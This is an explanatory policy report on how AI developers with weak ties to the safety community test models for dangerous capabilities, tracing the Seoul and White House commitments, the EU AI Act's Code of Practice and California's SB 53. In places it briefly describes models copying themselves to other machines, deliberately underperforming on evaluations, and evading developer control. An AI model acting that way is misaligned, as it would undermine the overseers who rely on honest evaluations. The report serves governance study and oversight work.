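# Dangerous capability testing at AI developers with weak ties to the AI safety community

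## What is being compared, and why these developers

Dangerous capability testing measures whether an AI model could help cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Developers run the tests on their most capable general-purpose models, mostly before release, and some publish the results in a document called a model card or system card.

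Dangerous capability testing developed within the AI safety community, a network of researchers, non-profits, funders and evaluators concerned about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had close ties to that network from early on. Many other developers did not, including Meta, xAI, Mistral, the large Chinese companies, and established firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. A model that can help someone build a bioweapon is no less dangerous when its developer lacks those ties, so it matters whether these developers also test, how thoroughly they do it, and what leads them to do it.

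### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's ability to do extreme harm from its propensity to use that ability. Dangerous capability tests measure the ability. The paper defines "extreme" as something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lists nine abilities worth testing, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model copying itself to other machines and paying for the computing it uses there). Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or behaves badly.

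Refusal testing measures whether a model declines a harmful request, rather than whether it could help with one, so even a perfect refusal score is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows answers from an early GPT-4 beside answers from the version it launched. The early model answered a question about making a dangerous chemical at home, and the launch model declined. Training a model to refuse may leave most of its knowledge in place, so a user who gets around the refusal regains the ability. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the release.

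Ordinary content moderation is also different from dangerous capability testing. It deals with problems such as hate speech, harassment, sexual material and bad medical advice, most of which are harmful but not catastrophic. Google separated the two kinds of work in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. It ran content tests on every version that went into a Google product, but ran dangerous capability tests only on versions whose greater or new abilities might prove dangerous.

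The same report has a good example of each main type of test. For biology, Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions and had specialists grade the answers for accuracy and for how much a non-expert could do with them. For cyber, it gave the models a command line and capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. The largest model solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning.

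Google ran these tests on models that already had safety training, so refusals may have lowered some scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) addresses this problem by having testers also use versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question, on the theory that a determined attacker would do the same.

### Frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what result would trigger action, and what that action is. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards or stop.

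The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the industry body's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) assess dangerous capabilities. The developer first assesses whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If so, it adds safeguards and assesses whether the model is then safe enough to release or train further.

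Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a known type of threat. If a model still scored "high" after safeguards, OpenAI could keep developing it but could not release it. At "critical", OpenAI also had to stop developing the model.

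A developer can publish a safety framework without testing well or even setting capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reviewed twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a low score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks and found that a company that adopted the leading practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent, triple the median.

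### The baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its framework first, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) named bioweapons as the first area for its misuse tests, which it was still developing, and set its autonomy threshold at a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help. It also promised to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December 2023 and tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced thresholds on 17 May 2024 for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and the company hoped to have the whole scheme working by early 2025. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework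 is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted seven thresholds, with new tests due at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). All three companies had begun testing models for dangerous abilities before they published a framework. The frameworks have since changed. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to v3.4, OpenAI later removed persuasion from its framework, and Google DeepMind (2025) added more capability levels to its own in an April 2026 update.

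### Who counts as weakly tied

A developer's ties to the AI safety community are a matter of degree. Outsiders can look for signs of them in who founded and leads the company, who funds it, who staffs and advises its safety work, and who outside the company tests its models.

The three baseline companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have strong ties to the AI safety community. Shevlane and Farquhar wrote their paper with staff from all three and researchers from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, two non-profits in that community. ARC tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before release. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on its September 2023 framework and later became METR. Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of AI safety research, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic.

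Meta has much weaker ties to the AI safety community. Mark Zuckerberg founded and controls the company, advertising pays for its models, and for more than a decade its best-known AI scientist was Yann LeCun, who publicly dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe. Meta does belong to the Frontier Model Forum with the three baseline companies, which ties it to the industry's safety work, though not to the community that started that work.

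Mistral's ties to the AI safety community look weak on all four signs. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in 2023, and it funded its growth with venture capital and, later, money from European industry.

The large Chinese developers include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Their founders and most of their money came from Chinese universities, finance and the internet business. But China has its own researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk, so weak ties to a mostly American and British network do not show a lack of concern.

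The corporate adopters are Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and G42, companies that published a framework but did not come out of the safety community. Describing Microsoft and Amazon as weakly tied to that community is a little doubtful, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Those ties are commercial, but they could give each company a close view of how a strongly tied developer tests.

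xAI is the hardest company to place. Elon Musk, its founder, was also a co-founder of OpenAI. He wrote in 2017 that AI safety was a far greater risk than North Korea and later called for a pause in AI development, as Fortune (2023) recounted at xAI's launch. The new company's website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to a second report by Fortune (2023). On founder and advisers, then, xAI started out closer to the safety community than Meta.

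Later accounts from inside the company point the other way, though they disagree about who was at fault. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued in 2026, claiming that the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). He says Musk ordered proper safety processes and a co-founder ignored the order (summarised in Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*). Former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk. One of them said he was trying to make the model less restrained because he equates safety with censorship (relayed by the Greek site Liberal.gr's *xAI*). These are all allegations from former employees. It seems fairest to say that xAI's organisation has weak ties to the AI safety community, while its founder's stated beliefs tie him strongly to it. This makes xAI a useful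 case, because if it tested late or lightly, a worried founder and a well-connected adviser were not enough to ensure early and thorough testing.

### What the comparison can tell

A randomized experiment would best show whether contact with the safety community makes AI developers test for dangerous capabilities, but nobody can randomly choose which developers have that contact. The next best option is a natural experiment, which compares groups formed by circumstances rather than by a researcher. For example, two similar towns on either side of a state border, with different speed limits, are a natural experiment on road deaths. AI developers can be grouped by where the company came from. These groups are far from random, because the companies also differ in size, country, business model and the strength of their models, so the comparison can suggest causes more easily than prove them.

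A practice like testing can spread between organisations, a process that sociologists call diffusion, by three routes.

The first is persuasion and shared staff, where someone who cares about the problem joins or advises a company and convinces it to run tests. If this happened, the tests would probably be voluntary, start soon after particular people arrived, and use methods those people already knew.

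A company may also imitate its competitors, because customers and investors expect a framework or because copying the leader is the safe choice. If so, several similar documents should appear soon after the leaders publish theirs, possibly with less testing behind them.

If companies are responding to legal pressure, they are likely to publish close to a deadline, follow the wording of the statute and do no more than it requires. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk.

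The routes are hard to tell apart even among the three baseline companies. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice", which is persuasion by an outside group. Three months later OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing policies of this kind and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. Dragan and her co-authors wrote that DeepMind's version followed an "emerging approach". That reads like imitation, but many of the people involved already knew each other and had written papers together.

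### A scale of thoroughness

Companies use the phrase "safety testing" for very different amounts of work. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored developers on openness, awarded a point for published evaluations of intentional harm and treated standard broad benchmarks as likely to be enough. A comparison of dangerous capability testing needs a more detailed scale.

1. Nothing disclosed. The developer may have tested in private, but no outsider can tell.
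2. Refusal tests only. The public learns how often the model declines and nothing about what it could do if it complied.
3. Knowledge benchmarks. These are exam-style questions on hazardous subjects, such as the more than 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards that Google put to Gemini. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but knowing the facts is a long way from carrying out an attack.
4. Agentic tasks and expert red teaming. The model works through a job of many steps with real tools, or specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of it. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI reported a score of zero over 100 trials on tasks of autonomous replication, although the model managed some of the sub-steps.
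5. Uplift studies. People attempt a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for one, with and without the model's help. OpenAI's red teamers did something like this informally when they compared GPT-4 with search engines and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
6. Thresholds that bind a release. A test result obliges the developer to act. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that the model had crossed none of its thresholds but had gained enough cyber ability to set off a response plan, with more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. By contrast, xAI's framework lists thresholds that the company "may utilize", which binds nobody.
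7. Outside testers with access before release. ARC had this for GPT-4, within limits: it could not fine-tune the model and never saw the final version.

Developers do not take these steps in order. OpenAI gave ARC access at least nine months before it published any threshold, and a company can run uplift studies in biology while doing nothing on autonomy. A single grade for each company would hide this, so it is more useful to record which steps each developer has taken, for which danger, and when. Results are also hard to compare across companies. According to *FUSE* (2026), much existing testing is specific to one vendor or one capability, and the measurements do not combine into a single profile. The scale therefore compares the kinds of test that developers ran, not the scores.

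## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and who kept them

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published one. Most of the other thirteen had weak ties to the AI safety community, and all thirteen had to publish a framework by the same deadline, so the commitments are a useful test of whether a public promise can get such companies to start testing for dangerous capabilities.

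### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four matter most for testing.

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would also consider results from outside evaluators, but again only "as appropriate", so outside testing was optional.
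- **Thresholds.** Companies would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would check whether a model had crossed a threshold and how close it was. They would also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
- **Safeguards.** Companies would explain how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft.
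- **Halting.** Companies would continue to develop or deploy a model only if they judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds. In the extreme case, if no safeguard could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other four paragraphs cover improving these methods, assigning staff and resources to them, reporting progress to the public, and explaining how outsiders are involved. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, a little under nine months later. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for missing the deadline.

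Two gaps in the text became important later. First, it does not specify which severe risks a framework should cover, so each company could pick its own. The UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, contained an early sign of this. In it, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. Second, the text applies only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to assess, although the promise to publish has no exceptions.

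### Where the text came from

Most of the ideas in the Seoul text already existed in the frameworks of the three baseline companies. METR says it introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* dates their start to late 2023 and counts a METR primer among the first documents. The Seoul text has the same basic sequence of tests, thresholds, safeguards and halting, and its halting paragraph resembles the promise to pause in Anthropic's 2023 framework.

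People from the AI safety community also publicly supported the commitments. The UK government quoted METR founder Beth Barnes and Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dan Hendrycks commented as xAI's safety adviser. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the commitments would spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". This suggests that the safety community and the companies closest to it strongly influenced the text, though it doesn't show who drafted which paragraph.

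The Seoul text differs from Anthropic's framework mainly in being vaguer. It names no dangers, while Anthropic's framework named bioweapons and models that copy themselves. It also lets companies base thresholds on risk estimates, safeguards or deployment settings, as well as capabilities. This vagueness probably made it easier for sixteen companies with very different products to sign.

Developers with weak ties to the safety community got the idea of thresholds from that community, but governments asked them to adopt it. The Seoul commitments therefore combined persuasion with mild political pressure, and do not fit neatly into any one of the three routes of diffusion. Their wording also spread beyond the signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the commitments and a separate pledge by Chinese industry.

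### Who published, and when

Four more companies joined just before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that the UK government had added Nvidia, the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, and Magic, a Californian company that wants to build general AI by automating coding and research. The table sorts all twenty signatories by when they first published a framework. It is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the published frameworks and the signatories that had not yet published one.

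| First framework | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Summer 2024 | Naver (June), Magic (July) |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |

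Half of the twelve frameworks appeared in the eight days up to the deadline. Before that, the last of the original sixteen companies to publish a first framework was Naver, in June 2024. Nvidia seems to have been slightly late. An earlier copy of METR's list already included xAI's draft but still had Nvidia among the companies without a framework. METR (2025) counted Nvidia's framework in a March 2025 report.

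The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had published frameworks. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported these results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short.

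In comparing the twelve frameworks, METR looked for capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Nine frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development, but METR's entries show only six with all three elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's and xAI's have no conditions for halting development, and Cohere's has none of the three.

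On paper, six of the twenty signatories adopted the core of the Seoul text, and three of those six were companies with weak ties to the AI safety community that published in the week of the deadline. This count is generous because METR recorded whether a framework had each element, not how strict it was. For example, Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out that it is unclear whether a model would meet this standard if another model could enable the same attack.

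### The signatories without a framework

By METR's count in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, six signatories had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute (a research centre in Abu Dhabi that makes the Falcon models) and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu).

IBM and Samsung partly kept their commitments. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not write a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI models that run on devices such as phones. Neither document meets the terms of the Seoul commitments, though both companies could say that they do not build frontier models.

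Inflection has a similar excuse. Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, so the company may have had little left to write a framework about. The excuse is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which were both trying to compete with the leading American models.

Sources disagree about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a framework by late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, recorded in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that Z.ai had published one and was implementing it as of November 2025. A month later, METR still listed Zhipu among the companies without one. The institute based some of its entries on companies' survey answers, while METR looked for a public document, so METR's entry is probably the better guide to what outsiders could read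 at the time.

There seems to be no new count for late 2026 of the signatories that have not yet published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published and updated fuller frameworks. None of the six is among them.

### Did the promise cause the frameworks?

The timing is the best evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI had all seen Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks more than a year earlier. If their competitors' example had been enough, some of them would probably have published in 2024. Instead, all six published within eight days of each other, just before a summit where governments expected to see the results. The Center for AI Policy likewise wrote that Meta's release was not entirely voluntary,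 because the company had already made a commitment in Seoul.

All twelve companies on METR's list have signed the commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither signed nor published a framework. This is only weak evidence that the commitments led companies to publish, because companies that are willing to write a framework are also more willing to promise one. Magic, for instance, published its framework about seven months before it appeared among the signatories.

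The deadline is also a better explanation of when companies published than of whether they would have published at all. In February 2025 the European Union was already drafting a code of practice for its AI Act, and a company that expected to need a framework for European regulators had little reason to miss the Paris deadline. Legal pressure has since grown. The Future of Life Institute noted that the fuller frameworks of 2026 came as American and European compliance deadlines approached, although it thought these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

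Sceptics can also point out that a company risked little by ignoring its promise. Governments had tolerated similar lapses before. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Three had not yet given that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The Paris summit then put little pressure on companies that arrived without a framework. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the leaders there preferred to talk about speeding up AI progress.

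Some companies kept the promise in a way that required little of them. Hersey (2025), in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*, reported that Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface told an audience in Paris that the new documents had a lot of language like "we may decide". Cohere's Sara Hooker said at the same event that her company had focused on privacy and security, while others focused on "more sci fi, long-term risks". Even Google, which had published before Seoul, wrote in its February 2025 update that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

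The Seoul commitments probably led several companies with weak ties to the AI safety community to write frameworks in early 2025, including some with real thresholds and halting conditions. The evidence that the commitments led these companies to test their models more is much weaker.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a safety framework. Of the other ten original signatories, only Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI did. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the Forum members with weak ties to the AI safety community, behaved more like the three baseline companies than like Mistral or Zhipu.

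### The White House commitments as a parallel

An earlier set of promises shows the same pattern. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to have people attack the companies' own models to find dangers, including autonomous action and help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

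In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They checked each of the sixteen companies against every indicator, making 480 judgements. They excluded news reports and leaks, and gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

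The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

It is difficult to tell whether signing early or belonging to the Forum matters, because all but one of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 (Inflection) are Forum members. The group also includes the largest developers, which have more staff to write public documents and get more questions from journalists and politicians. Both sets of promises are therefore equally consistent with companies imitating their close competitors and with large companies disclosing more because they are under scrutiny.

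The scores are also a weak measure of dangerous capability testing, because only three of the 30 indicators deal directly with companies attacking their own models. Others cover watermarks, privacy and education. A company can score well overall but badly on a commitment that matters for catastrophic risk. The average score for protecting model parameters from theft was 17 per cent, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Some may have had protections they did not describe, since most of the commitments did not require disclosure.

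Wang and colleagues partly blame the design of the White House commitments, which came with no way to monitor what companies did. They suggest that future commitments should require a public report after, say, six months. The Seoul commitments came closer to this because they required a particular document by a particular date, so METR and the Midas Project could name the companies that had not produced one.

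## Legal duties to test in the European Union and the United States

Companies could break the White House and Seoul commitments without penalty, but two laws have since made parts of them compulsory. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to test their most advanced models for severe risks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Each law covers some developers with weak ties to the AI safety community and leaves out others, so researchers can compare what companies do with and without a legal duty.

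### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51 (copy at ai-act-law.eu), a model is presumed to have the capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

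A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at a time, multiplied by the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model when it came out in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore get close to the frontier without automatically falling under the rules.

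Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules; and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

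The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For a company with annual revenue of $200 billion, roughly Meta's, the maximum fine would be $6 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, though that would have little effect on an open-weight one.

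### What the Code of Practice adds

Guidance on what a good evaluation looks like is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, rather than in the Act itself. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't must show the Commission some other adequate means of complying. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial guide to the text, points out that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

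Only one of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has the full text. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the chapter requires every signatory to assess the same four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
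- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The last of these goes beyond OpenAI's own framework, which no longer covered persuasion.

Each signatory must write a framework that divides each of the four risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next one. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before it proceeds.

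The chapter's rules for testing are much more specific than the Seoul text. Testers must try to draw out a model's full abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they should get access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It lists uplift studies as an option but does not require them, so a company could comply with question sets, agentic tasks and red teaming.

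Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the company searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that is already on the market or has been through the full process. The company must know the reference model in detail, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This second exception could cover a minor model but would be hard to use for a new flagship.

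Signatories put the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include every relevant test result, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. But signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European developer could test thoroughly and publish almost nothing, so a lack of published results is weaker evidence of neglected testing after August 2025 than it was before.

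### Who signed, and why

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Mistral, Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, Nvidia, Naver, G42, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu are not on the list.

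The Commission promised signatories of the EU code of practice less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025, for MLex) reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company could find these reasons to sign convincing without worrying about catastrophic risk. Mistral signed in the same month that its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a pause to the AI Act.

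Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. This is consistent with Elon Musk's stated concern about AI risk, but a simpler explanation is that xAI expected the copyright rules to cost it more than the safety rules. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration sided with the companies and accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign.

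Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Several signatories, such as ServiceNow and Fastweb, are not known for frontier models, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of developers. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the duty to test. Meta, which refused, has to meet the same Article 55 requirements as Mistral, which signed, but Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

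### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

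A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also fall into one of three categories, which do not include manipulation: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

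California's SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not prescribe particular tests or require outside evaluation, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. It does require publication, which the EU mostly does not, so SB 53 will probably do more than the AI Act to change what outsiders can see and less to change what companies do in private.

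New York's RAISE Act becomes enforceable on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers. Neither it nor the RAISE Act was in force when any company in this comparison wrote its first framework.

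### Which developers the laws reach

The table below estimates which companies the laws cover, based on public information about each company's computing power, revenue and markets. The RAISE Act should cover roughly the same companies as SB 53.

| Developer | EU duty to test | Signed the EU safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | No | Very likely |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, counting affiliates' revenue |
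| Mistral | Very likely | Yes | Probably not in 2026, because of revenue |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Probably | Yes | Enough revenue; compute unclear |
| Nvidia | Probably | No | Enough revenue; compute unclear |
| Cohere | Unclear | Yes | Probably not, because of revenue |
| Naver, G42 | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | Depends on the model and whether they offer it in the EU | No | Enough revenue; compute unclear |
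| DeepSeek, Zhipu | Depends on the model and whether they offer it in the EU | No | Probably not, because of revenue |

The entries for Meta and Mistral are among the more certain in the EU column. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named both among the developers whose models the new rules would cover. The Chinese entries are the least certain, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 can fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

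If legal duties make companies test, we would expect Meta and xAI to have changed their practice most between mid-2025 and early 2026, because both laws cover them. We would also expect Mistral to have tested more from August 2025, though it may not have disclosed this, and Naver and G42 to have changed little. xAI rewrote its framework for these laws, which fits the first prediction. Companies published the frameworks of early 2025 before either law applied.

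The EU column may also change. The lead drafters of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A higher threshold would presumably benefit Mistral. The Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

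### Who wrote the rules

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Asianet Newsable. Several of those who led the work on the safety chapter came from the AI safety community or close to it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the governance group. Both had co-written the 2023 paper on model evaluation by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. Other leaders came from elsewhere, including Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired the governance group.

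SB 53 has a similar history. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director advised xAI, co-sponsored SB 1047. The sponsors of SB 53 included two AI risk advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But Wiener also drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders.

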